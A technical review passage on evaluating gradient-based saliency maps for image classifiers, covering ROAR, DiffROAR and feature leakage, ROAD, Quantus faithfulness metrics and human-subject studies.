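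Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network can lose because altered images are unfamiliar to it. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of ImageNet test photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to identify the object. The original network failed mainly because it had not learned to classify such images. A steep fall in accuracy in a deletion test is therefore weak evidence that a map highlights the important pixels.

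### Training a new network on what is left

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is to let a network get used to the altered images. They call the procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network on the original photographs.
2. Compute a map for every training and test photograph, and rank the pixels of each by importance.
3. Replace the top t% of the pixels in every photograph with the average colour.
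4. Train a new network of the same design, from random starting weights, on the altered training photographs.
5. Measure its accuracy on the altered test photographs.

They did this for t = 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, training five new networks each time. A lower final accuracy indicates a better map. For comparison, they also ranked the pixels at random and with a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. Neither ranking depends on the network, so any explanation of the network should beat both.

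The table shows accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels. Food-101 contains photographs of dishes, and Birdsnap contains photographs of bird species.

| Ranking used to remove 90% of pixels | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No pixels removed) | 76.7% | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Random | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Sobel filter | 65.9% | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Plain gradient | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
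| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 11.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |

The plain gradient did worse than a random ranking on all three datasets at every value of t. The way Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels makes this result too weak to prove that gradients carry no useful information about importance, though people often cite it as proof.

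The ranking used signed gradient values, so a pixel with a gradient of −5 comes after one with a gradient of 0. When 90% of the pixels are gone, the remaining tenth have the most negative gradients. If large gradients of either sign mark informative pixels, this tenth should be unusually informative, and the final accuracy should be higher than with the random ranking, as it was.

Hooker and colleagues also ran a companion experiment that supports this reading, in which they kept the top-ranked pixels and replaced the rest. On Birdsnap, networks reached 57.5% accuracy when trained on only the top tenth of the gradient ranking, 56.1% on only the bottom tenth, and 37 to 38% on a random tenth. The top and bottom tenths were therefore about equally useful, and both were much more useful than random pixels.

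When Hooker and colleagues squared the gradients before ranking the pixels, the plain gradient slightly outperformed the random ranking. Squaring produces the same ranking as taking absolute values, as the usual saliency map does. The result is still poor for a method that has access to all the network's weights.

The last row of the table is harder to explain. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient, but squaring the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them made it far better than any other method in the table. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the squared version tends to remove whole objects, while single gradients remove scattered pixels, but they left open why the squared version did so much better.

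### Comparing the top of the ranking with the bottom

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, adapted ROAR to test one specific assumption, that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction than pixels with smaller ones. They trained one network on images that keep only the k% of pixel values with the largest gradients, and another on images that keep only the k% with the smallest. All other values became zero. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the difference in accuracy:

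DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

If retraining on the top k% of pixels gives 70% accuracy and retraining on the bottom k% gives 60%, the score is 10 points. A random ranking scores 0 on average, and a negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful. Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the absolute value of the predicted class's logit gradient, which avoids the problem with signs.

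The experiments compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones on each of four datasets: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 (80,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes).

| Dataset | Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Two hidden layers | Positive | Positive, and larger |
| Fashion-MNIST | Two hidden layers | About zero | Positive |
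| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative when k is below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | Negative when k is below 40% | Positive |

For one robust network on SVHN, keeping only the top-ranked 5% of values gave an accuracy about 40 points higher than keeping only the bottom-ranked 5%. Training with a larger budget raised the scores further on all four datasets.

Whether the score is negative depends on the type of network. At k = 20%, standard training gave about −5 points for DenseNet-121 but +2 for InceptionV3 and +1 for VGG-11, while robust versions of all three scored about 15. So in general, standard gradients barely separate useful pixels from useless ones, and they reverse the order only for some networks.

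Shah and colleagues found that filling the removed values with random noise made no difference on CIFAR-10, and neither did changing the training settings for the new networks. When they replaced the logit gradient with the gradient of the training loss, the standard ResNets again had negative scores, this time for k below 30%. For a correctly classified image, the loss gradient differs from the contrastive gradient only in sign, which a ranking by absolute value ignores. The poor scores therefore cannot be due only to the part of the logit gradient that all classes share.

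### A digit and a patch without information

Because nobody knows which pixels of a real photograph a network relies on, Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the useful pixels were. Each image has two 28-by-28-pixel blocks, one above the other. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other holds a square crossed by a few straight and slanted lines, which is the same for both classes. Each block is equally likely to be on top.

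Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy. When Shah and colleagues blacked out the block with the square, almost every prediction stayed the same, so the networks were using the digit to choose the class. Yet the gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit.

One possible reason is that the digit can be in either the top or the bottom block. In a control dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, the digit is always on top, and the gradients of standard networks trained on it highlighted the digit but not the square. When the digit was at the bottom, these networks' accuracy fell to about 55%, barely above chance, so they had learned to use only the top block.

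Shah and colleagues call the effect feature leakage. The gradient for one image highlights where useful features appear in other images as well as in that image. They found the same pattern with other pairs of digits and with all ten. Gradients before and after training were uncorrelated, so they also ruled out the possibility that the noise is left over from the random starting weights.

Leakage also occurs with methods other than input gradients. Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and layer-wise relevance propagation also highlighted the square on BlockMNIST. So did occlusion, which covers small patches of the image and records how much the output changes. Occlusion uses no derivatives, so its result suggests that the output does depend on the contents of the second block, though too weakly to change the predicted class.

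### Leakage in ten coordinates

Shah and colleagues also prove that leakage occurs in a simplified version of BlockMNIST. Each input consists of d blocks of numbers and has a label y, which is +1 or −1. One of the first d/2 blocks, chosen at random, contains y times a fixed pattern. The last d/2 blocks never contain a pattern, and every block has a little random noise of size η.

The network is infinitely wide, with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Chizat and Bach had shown that if training such a network converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier, meaning one that, for a fixed total size of the weights, gives the most decisive output on its least decisive training example. By the theorem, when η is below 1/(10d), there is a max-margin classifier whose loss gradient, for every input in the data, has the same non-zero length on each of the first d/2 blocks and is zero on all the others.

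The smallest case that Shah and colleagues tested has ten blocks of one number each and no noise. Every input then has nine zeros and a single +1 or −1 in one of the first five positions, and the label is the sign of that number. Let s be the sum of the first five numbers. Up to a constant factor, the classifier from the proof is

f(x) = max(0, 1 + s) − max(0, 1 − s)

Take the input with a 1 in the third position and zeros elsewhere. Here s = 1 and f = 2, so the classifier correctly predicts +1. But f depends on the input only through s, and each of the first five numbers contributes equally to s. The gradient is therefore the same at all five positions and zero at the other five:

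∇f ∝ (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

A person looking at this map could not tell that the third position holds the evidence. Shah and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on these data, and the networks' gradients had this form.

A classifier could also look at each position separately:

h(x) = Σ_i [max(0, 3x_i − 1) − max(0, −3x_i − 1)], summed over the first five positions

For the same input, only the term for the third position is active, so the gradient is non-zero only there. Standard training does not favour the second classifier because it produces a smaller output from the same total size of weights, about 0.03 on this input compared with about 0.20 for the first.

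Adversarial training favors h instead of f. If an attacker lowers every number by 0.35, s falls from 1 to −0.75, and f changes sign. For h, the third position still contributes 3 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.95, and the other four contribute −0.05 each, so the total is 0.75 and the prediction doesn't change. Networks that Shah and colleagues trained against attacks of this size had gradients that singled out the right position.

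They have no proof for the robust case, only a conjecture that h is the max-margin classifier when the budget is close to 0.5. This can't be right for ten coordinates, because lowering every number by 0.5 gives 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = −1.5, so h fails. The general idea may still hold, since a version with a higher threshold at each position would withstand budgets just below 0.5, and its gradient would single out the same position.

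Whether leakage is a fault depends on what the map is for. In the ten-coordinate case, raising the first or the third number by 0.1 has the same effect on s, and the gradient is correctly the same for both. It shows where a change would affect the output, including places that are now empty. Shah and colleagues accept that such highlights seem natural on reflection, but point out that most people use a map to find the parts of the image that led to the prediction. A map with leakage misleads people who use it this way.

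Multiplying the gradient by the input would solve the problem in the ten-coordinate case, since four of the five highlighted positions contain zeros, but it would not work on BlockMNIST, where the second block also has bright lines. Integrated Gradients includes this multiplication and still highlighted the square.

Leakage also does not explain the negative DiffROAR scores. In the ten-coordinate case, a new network reaches 100% accuracy if we keep the top five positions and 50%, which is chance, if we keep the bottom five. DiffROAR is then 50 points, the highest possible score for two equally common classes. If we keep only one position, the top-ranked one (chosen at random among the five that tie) holds the label a fifth of the time, so accuracy is 60%, against 50% for the bottom-ranked one. Leakage can bring a score closer to zero, but something else must have made the pixels with small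 gradients more useful on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10.

### Information in the data and use by the network

Retraining removes the problem of unfamiliar images, but it replaces the network that the map was meant to explain. The new network's accuracy shows how much information about the label is left in the altered images. It doesn't directly show what the original network used.

For the classifier that recognises cats by their checked blankets, a faithful map of the "cat" logit marks the blanket. If we remove the blanket from every photograph and retrain, the new network can learn to recognise the cats themselves and may be just as accurate. ROAR would then give a low score to a map that describes the original classifier perfectly.

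The opposite can also happen, as a small example shows. Let the label be the sign of z, and let a classifier receive three inputs that share a large random disturbance n:

x₁ = z + n, x₂ = n, x₃ = n

Since x₁ = z + n and x₂ = x₃ = n, the rule x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃ recovers z exactly. Setting x₂ to zero changes the result to z + ½n, which is mostly noise, so this rule relies heavily on x₂. But a classifier retrained without x₂ can use x₁ − x₃ and is again perfect, so x₂ counts as unimportant under ROAR.

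Hooker and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with much the same structure. Four of the 16 inputs carried information about the label, and all 16 shared a disturbance. They removed the 12 uninformative inputs first, which they regard as the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 were gone. They take this as evidence that a test without retraining is misleading. However, the original classifier probably used the uninformative inputs to cancel the disturbance, so the quick fall may have accurately reflected what the classifier depended on.

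In defence of ROAR, Hooker and colleagues argue that a drop in accuracy after retraining very likely means that the original network also used the removed pixels. If accuracy doesn't drop, they accept that the information may be present elsewhere in the image. Shah and colleagues assume that networks of the same design learn similar features when trained on the original and the altered images, and they call this the main limitation of both ROAR and DiffROAR. They cite studies in which separately trained networks learned similar features, but those networks were trained on the same images, whereas the retrained ones are trained on images with most of the pixels missing.

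Shah and colleagues also computed DiffROAR without retraining. Standard ResNets again did badly and robust ones did well, so retraining alone did not cause the result for ResNets. Among the networks with two hidden layers, both standard and robust models did well. They distrust these figures because so many pixels are missing from the images.

### Holes that reveal the class

Another objection is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. Suppose a map of a handwritten 7 marks exactly the white strokes. Replacing them with grey leaves a grey 7 on a black background, which a retrained network can still read easily, so accuracy stays high and a perfect map looks worthless. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) calls this class information leakage.

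A random ranking leaves no such outline, which gives it an unfair advantage in ROAR and may partly explain why the plain gradient scored worse. In the companion experiment, where the aim is to keep accuracy high, the outline helps the gradient instead. The 57.5% on Birdsnap may therefore be partly due to the pattern of the kept pixels as well as their colours. DiffROAR is less affected because the masks for the top and the bottom of the ranking both have shapes. At k = 50% each mask is the exact negative of the other, so their outlines contain the same information. This is not true for smaller k, and the negative scores of the standard ResNets occurred when k was below 40%.

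Rong and colleagues reduce the leakage by filling each removed pixel with an estimate based on its neighbours, plus a little noise. To check this, they trained another network to distinguish original pixels from filled ones, and it was much less accurate than with a fixed fill colour. With the new filling, results with and without retraining also agreed well enough that they dropped the retraining. The resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), takes much less computation than ROAR and tests the original network rather than a retrained one.

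ROAD does not remove every bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two ways of choosing which pixels to remove from bird photographs, neither of which depends on the network or the image. One picks random single pixels, and the other picks one random rectangle of the same total area.

| Share of the image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
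| Accuracy with random pixels removed | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy with a random rectangle removed | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so a network can estimate a missing pixel from those around it, but not the inside of a large hole. A map that marks connected areas therefore has an advantage over a grainy one, even if the areas are arbitrary. This probably explains some of the success of squared SmoothGrad, which removes whole objects.

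Song and colleagues then blurred real maps, including plain gradients, and ran the tests on three datasets. Blurring lowered the average accuracy, and so improved the score, in 76 of 81 comparisons for ROAR and 78 of 81 for ROAD. Across methods, the smoothness of the removed area accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR scores.

Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. Song and colleagues show with a small example that a score can improve even when this information disappears completely. Each input consists of two random bits, and the label is the first. An explanation marks one of the two bits as important, and which one depends on the model. If we replace every explanation with one that always marks the first bit, the explanations no longer depend on the model. But removing the first bit leaves a retrained network with no information about the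 label, so the ROAR score improves.

The experiments with real maps are less conclusive. A blurred map contains no more information than the original, but it may still be a better estimate of importance, just as an average of noisy measurements is often closer to the truth than any one of them. When Rao and colleagues blurred Integrated Gradients maps, the maps located the right photograph in a grid more reliably. Blurring could improve ROAR scores partly for the same reason. But even a random rectangle gets an excellent score, so a better ROAR or ROAD score alone does not show that one map is more faithful than another.

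Plain gradients score poorly partly because of this bias. They are among the grainiest maps, and a network can easily fill in scattered pixels. The bias has less effect on DiffROAR when the top and bottom pixels are about equally scattered, but it could explain negative scores if the pixels with small gradients form larger connected areas, such as patches of even colour. Shah and colleagues did not report how connected the kept pixels were.

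### Deleting one patch at a time

Another way to avoid unfamiliar images is to train the network on images with missing patches, then explain and test that same network. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse et al., 2024) proposes a test of this kind, the in-domain single-deletion score. On ImageNet, the test divides each image into 16 fixed patches and deletes one at a time. The score is the rank correlation between the importance that a map gives each patch and the change in output when that patch is missing. The deleted patch has the same shape in every image, so its outline cannot reveal the class.

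Hesse and colleagues ranked 23 methods in this way. Integrated Gradients could outperform methods based on activation maps or on covering parts of the image, although it had done worse than random rankings in ROAR. They also found that the sign of the values matters more than people had assumed. In ROAR, ignoring the signs had improved the scores of all the simple gradient methods. The two tests define importance differently. The single-deletion score ranks a patch last if removing it raises the output, whereas in ROAR a pixel that is evidence against a class can be as informative as one that is evidence for it.

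*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) used the same score to compare newer methods with established ones. Averaged over three networks, the correlation was 0.24 for Integrated Gradients with 32 steps, 0.34 for DeepLIFT and 0.18 for RISE. The main comparison did not include the plain gradient. RISE scored below Integrated Gradients here but well above it on ResNet-50 in the insertion and deletion tests of Muzellec and colleagues, so the choice of removal test can reverse the order of two methods. KernelSHAP had the highest correlation, 0.45. *DECAF* lists it separately because it estimates importance by deleting the same patches as the test, which gives it an advantage.

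Each patch in the single-deletion score covers a sixteenth of the image, so the score cannot test whether a map is right about the detail within a patch, which is where a plain gradient differs most from a coarse heatmap. Deleting one patch at a time also misses evidence that is present twice, as in the two-input network of Shrikumar and colleagues, because the other copy remains. A map that marks both copies will therefore seem wrong.

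## Scoring gradients with a suite of automatic metrics

Many researchers now test explanations with software libraries, such as the open-source Quantus, that compute several scores at once without human judges or retraining. Its *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* lists 35 measures in six categories, including 12 for faithfulness. Satkiewicz and colleagues used Quantus to compare plain gradients with several established methods and one of their own. They tested ResNet-50 and a Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT) on 1,000 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and VGG11 on 500. Plain gradients did worse on most measures, but the largest gap was on a score that depends on the units of the explanation map.

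### A softened backward pass

Semantic Pullback changes only the backward pass, so the network's predictions stay the same. Soft Pullback, the basic version, replaces the on-off switch at each ReLU with a factor of Φ(z/τ), where z is the ReLU's input, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ sets how gradual the switch is. With τ = 1, an input of 0.5 lets 69% of the signal through, −0.5 lets 31% through, and −3 lets almost nothing through. At a max-pooling layer, the signal spreads over the whole window, with the largest share going to the largest value.

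Soft Pullback is meant to approximate an average over similar images. If z fluctuated around its present value with a standard deviation of τ, the ReLU would be on for a fraction Φ(z/τ) of the time. SmoothGrad estimates a similar average from many noisy copies, while Soft Pullback needs only one backward pass. But the approximation assumes that units fluctuate independently, which is doubtful when many units respond to the same feature. Satkiewicz and colleagues did not include SmoothGrad, which would have been the obvious comparison.

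A second version, Double Pullback, adds twice the soft pullback to the image and computes the pullback again from there.

### Plain gradients on five measures

Let e(x) be the map for image x and S the logit it explains. Infidelity measures how well the map predicts the effect of a change I to the image:

average over I of [ e(x)·I − (S(x) − S(x − I)) ]²

The first term is the logit drop the map predicts, and the bracket after it is the actual drop. Quantus changes the image by replacing square patches.

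Max-sensitivity measures stability. It adds slight noise δ several times and records the largest relative change in the map:

max over δ of ‖e(x) − e(x + δ)‖ / ‖e(x)‖

Faithfulness correlation replaces many random sets of pixels. For each set, it adds up the map's values at those pixels and records the drop in the logit. It then computes the Pearson correlation between the sums and the drops. Faithfulness estimate also correlates sums with drops, but it replaces blocks of pixels in order from the highest value in the map to the lowest. Random Logit compares the map for the true class with the map for another class chosen at random.

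| Measure | Gradient, ResNet-50 | Gradient, VGG11 | Gradient, PVT | Double Pullback, ResNet-50 | Double Pullback, VGG11 | Double Pullback, PVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 598 | 378 | 48.6 | 64.1 | 35.1 | 3.9 |
| Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | 1.120 | 1.008 | 1.252 | 0.157 | 0.255 | 1.123 |
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.061 | 0.034 |
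| Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | 0.189 | 0.158 | 0.549 | 0.546 | 0.568 | 0.498 |
| Random Logit (lower is better) | −0.038 | −0.043 | −0.002 | −0.070 | 0.023 | 0.078 |

The max-sensitivity scores confirm that plain gradients are unstable. For maps of equal length, a score of 1.12 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.37, and perpendicular maps would score √2 (about 1.41). Slight noise can therefore replace most of the map. Softening the gates nearly removes this instability on ResNet-50 but hardly helps on the transformer. Max-sensitivity does not measure whether a map is correct, since a method that returned the same map for every image would get a perfect score of 0. If the network's gradient really does change this abruptly, a stable map cannot represent it exactly.

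All the faithfulness correlations are close to zero. Even Double Pullback's map, at 0.105, accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the effects of removing random pixels. Satkiewicz and colleagues report a standard deviation between images of 0.098 to 0.110 for every method on ResNet-50. Quantus's tutorial uses 100 random sets of pixels per image, and with that many sets the correlation between two unrelated quantities has a standard deviation of about 0.1. If Satkiewicz and colleagues used the same number, nearly all the variation between images could be sampling error. The score of a single map would then be uninformative, though the averages over 1,000 images are still useful.

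On the transformer, the plain gradient beat every version of Semantic Pullback on both faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate. Satkiewicz and colleagues still describe Double Pullback as having the best overall trade-off there, emphasizing its low infidelity.

### Low Random Logit values mean different maps

Random Logit measures how similar the two maps are, so a low score is a sign that the map responds to the class. DEEL's *Random Logit Metric*, the documentation of another library's version, gives the same interpretation. Quantus uses SSIM as the similarity measure by default, and Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced it with the Pearson correlation. However, their main text calls the score a distance, as does the description of an early Quantus release on PyPI, a public index of Python software. Readers who take it as a distance would think a low score means that the maps are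 alike, which is a bad result for a test of class sensitivity.

The results are consistent with this interpretation. Deconvolution, an older method related to guided backpropagation that keeps only positive backward signals, scores 1.000 on ResNet-50, so its maps for different classes are practically identical. The plain gradient scores −0.038, so on average its maps for two classes are unrelated.

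Taking the absolute values of the same gradients changes the scores considerably, to 0.412 on ResNet-50, 0.411 on VGG11 and 0.560 on the transformer. These scores are close to the 0.461 that Li and colleagues found for the most and least likely classes. Large gradients for different classes therefore tend to occur at the same pixels, and much of the information about the class is in the signs, which the usual saliency map discards.

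The signed score also gives some evidence about the softmax shift. A large component shared by all the logit gradients would push the correlation between any two of them towards 1. An average near zero therefore suggests that the shared component is small in these trained networks, unless negative correlations between the class-specific parts offset it.

Ranking methods by how far below zero they score makes little sense. A method would get the best possible score, −1, if its map for "church" were the exact negative of its map for a random other class, and there is no reason to expect this of two unrelated classes. The spread of the scores matters more. On ResNet-50 it is larger for Double Pullback (0.386) than for the gradient (0.233), so pairs of Double Pullback maps are more often strongly alike or strongly opposed, even though both methods average near zero.

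### How scale can decide infidelity

Infidelity compares the change in the logit that a map predicts with the actual change, so it depends on the size of the map's values as well as their pattern. Suppose f(x) = 2x and we lower x by 1, so the output falls by 2. A map with the value 2 predicts this exactly and gets a perfect score of 0. A map with the value 20 predicts a fall of 20 and scores (20 − 2)² = 324. An empty map predicts no change and scores (0 − 2)² = 4, which is much better than 324. If we divide each non-empty map by its largest value to draw a heatmap, the maps with values 2 and 20 look the same despite their very different scores.

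Quantus can normalise maps before scoring them, but by default it does not do so for infidelity. Satkiewicz and colleagues do not list normalisation among the defaults they changed, and their results look like those of unnormalised maps. A third version of their method, Pullback Ascent, moves the image several steps of length 20 along the soft pullback and uses the total change as the map, so the map's size depends on the step length. On ResNet-50, Pullback Ascent has an infidelity of 366,000, against 65 for Soft Pullback, although their faithfulness estimates are nearly equal (0.555 and 0.547). Satkiewicz and colleagues attribute the high infidelity of gradients and of Pullback Ascent to sharp gates in the network, but a difference in scale could also produce it.

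The paper does not report the infidelity of an empty map, which would equal the average squared change in the logit when a patch is replaced. Quantus's default patch is 4 by 4 pixels, or 1/3,136 of a 224 by 224 image, and the paper mentions no change to it. For Soft Pullback's infidelity of 65 to beat an empty map's, replacing such a patch would typically have to move the logit by more than 8. This seems very unlikely, so an empty map might have had the best infidelity of all.

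Normalising the maps would make the comparison between 2 and 20 fair, since both would become 1 and score (1 − 2)² = 1. But it could also make an exact map score worse than an empty one. For f(x) = 0.1x, the exact map of 0.1 would become 1 and score 0.81, while an empty map would score 0.01. A better correction is to multiply each map by whatever factor gives it the lowest infidelity. Maps of 2 and 20 then both score 0, and the empty map still scores 4. Infidelity then measures whether the predicted changes are proportional to the actual ones, which is close to what faithfulness correlation already measures. The methods differ far less on that measure.

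Infidelity also treats every map as a list of slopes. For the function 2x at x = 3, gradient times input is 6, which is the correct contribution relative to zero. But if x decreases by 1, infidelity multiplies that 6 by 1 and predicts that the output drops by 6, when it actually drops by 2. According to the documentation of Captum, another explanation library, maps of local slopes are multiplied by changes of any size, while maps of contributions are multiplied by a 0 or 1 that indicates whether a feature is removed. Removing x = 3 lowers the output by 6, as gradient times input predicts.

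### Marks and measurements

The measurements support only some of the marks in Satkiewicz and colleagues' table of properties. They give the gradient a tick for depending on the class but not for perceptual alignment or stability, and they give their own method a tick for every property.

The gradient gets no tick for stability, which is consistent with its max-sensitivity. However, Semantic Pullback gets a tick even though its two main versions scored 1.224 and 1.123 on the transformer, close to the gradient's 1.252. The absolute gradient was the most stable method on that network, at 0.837, but it shares the gradient's row in the table, which has no tick for stability.

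That shared row also has a tick for class dependence, which fits the signed gradient but not its absolute value. Guided Grad-CAM gets no tick for class dependence, and Satkiewicz and colleagues call its maps largely independent of the target class because it scores 0.415 on Random Logit with ResNet-50. The absolute gradient scores almost the same, 0.412. The study gives no numerical score for perceptual alignment, so the marks for it are based on how the pictures look.

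### Do the metrics rank methods alike?

The faithfulness measures do not put seven established methods in roughly the same order when the methods are ranked by their published averages on ResNet-50, which suggests that the measures do not all capture the same property. The last column is for monotonicity correlation, which compares the map's total over a block of pixels with the average squared change in the output when the block is replaced.

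| Method | Infidelity | Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness estimate | Monotonicity correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Absolute gradient | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepLIFT | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| GradientSHAP | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Deconvolution | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Monotonicity correlation is almost unrelated to either. Infidelity has a negative rank correlation with all three, as low as −0.61 with faithfulness estimate. These correlations are rough because they cover only seven methods, some with nearly tied averages. Someone choosing a method from this table could justify gradient times input, guided Grad-CAM or deconvolution, depending on the metric. Deconvolution ranks first on faithfulness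 estimate even though its maps are the same for every class.

Some of the disagreement between metrics is legitimate. Faithfulness correlation takes into account the sign of a change in the logit, whereas monotonicity correlation squares the change and so ignores its sign. This may lower a signed gradient's monotonicity correlation, since its most negative entries can have effects as large as its most positive ones. Taking absolute values raises that score from 0.264 to 0.400 on VGG11, but only from 0.260 to 0.280 on ResNet-50. On ResNet-50 it also lowers the faithfulness estimate from 0.189 to −0.145 and raises infidelity from about 600 to 59 million, so no single way of processing the gradient is best on every measure.

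Other researchers report similar results. In their 2020 comparison, Li and colleagues found that no method did best on every metric, though Grad-CAM and RISE did fairly well on most. Hedström, first author of the paper that introduced Quantus, warns in *Tutorial INVICTA Spring School 2024* that using several metrics often leads to conflicting results. Sarpong and Commey note in their 2026 survey that evaluations on the same benchmarks have led to incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

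In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues tested whether even a single metric gives reliable scores. They borrowed their approach from psychological testing, where a good test should give consistent results. For each metric, they measured how closely the rankings of explanation methods agreed from image to image. They also checked whether different metrics scored the same maps consistently. They found that the metrics could be unreliable on both counts, and that implementation details, such as the values that replace removed pixels, could change the results substantially. They concluded that rankings of methods based on these metrics may be untrustworthy.

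A method with a better average score can still score worse on many images. On ResNet-50, the monotonicity correlation averages 0.531 for Soft Pullback and 0.260 for the gradient, but each has a standard deviation of more than 0.4 across images. If the two scores varied independently and roughly normally, the gradient would score higher on about a third of the images. The averages themselves seem repeatable. Deconvolution differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, and PVT uses a smooth activation function instead, so the two should be identical on PVT. Their average scores are almost the same, with infidelities of 48.1 and 48.6 and max-sensitivities of 1.255 and 1.252.

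The same score can also mean different things on different images, because some predictions are easier to disrupt than others. One way to interpret a score is to compare it with the score the same map gets when its pixel ranking is reversed. A faithful ranking should score much better than its reverse, and a map that does not has failed on that image, even if its score compares well with published averages.

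## Studies with human participants

Automatic metrics don't measure how people interpret a map. People may find a faithful map unreadable, or draw the wrong conclusion about the classifier from a tidy one. Researchers have therefore run experiments with people, but these measure quite different things. Some measure whether people like a map, or whether they trust the classifier more after seeing it. Others test whether people can tell which class a map explains. The most demanding experiments test whether a map helps people predict the classifier's answers or notice that the classifier is defective. A map that does well on one of these measures can do badly on another. Only a few of the experiments included plain gradients.

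### Ratings of plain-gradient maps

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, 65 master's and doctoral students with at least a year's experience in computer vision rated plain-gradient maps. Each student saw maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with one map per image from each of three networks: one with standard training, one with adversarial training, and one with both adversarial training and smoothing. The smoothing step comes after an early block of layers. It blurs each activation map, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the originals. This should remove some of the fine fluctuations before they reach the gradient.

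Students saw the 60 maps in random order, without the name of the network. For each map, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that it gave enough information to understand the decision, and how much they agreed that they trusted the classification based on the map. At the end, they compared the three networks' maps side by side and chose the easiest to understand.

| | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
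|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information (1 to 5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust in the classification (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |

Students often described the standard network's maps as "too noisy" and those from adversarial training as "sharper but incomplete". Smoothing raised the information rating by 0.34 but the trust rating by only 0.06. Even the best maps averaged only slightly above 3, the middle of the scale.

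The students trusted the standard network least, although they should have trusted it most on ordinary test images, because adversarial training roughly doubled the error rate on both datasets. Trusting the other two networks more would make sense if someone might have tampered with the images, but the students didn't know which network they were rating, so they could not have taken this into account.

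The study also had no comparison group that saw the classifications without a map, or with a map unrelated to the network. A clean outline from an edge detector might have received higher ratings than any of the three gradients.

Preference can still be a reasonable measure of whether maps match people's own ideas of what matters. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the regions of seven artworks that they considered relevant to a class such as "convex mirror", then ranked seven heatmaps for it. The methods included Grad-CAM and several related methods, but not plain gradients. A high rank in such a study means that a map matches the viewer's judgment, whether or not the model used the same regions.

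### Trust in wrong predictions

More trust is an improvement only if people come to trust correct predictions more than incorrect ones. In *HIVE* (2021), Kim and colleagues studied this with nearly 1,000 participants and four kinds of explanation. These were Grad-CAM and the explanations from BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, three networks designed to be easier to interpret. They did not test plain gradients. In one task, participants saw four predictions, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Explanations led people to trust predictions, including incorrect ones, but did not differ enough between correct and incorrect predictions for people to identify which were correct.

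*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises Kim and colleagues for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, since opinions on such questions vary widely. This criticism is fair for the ratings, but it applies less to the task with four predictions, because that task has a right answer.

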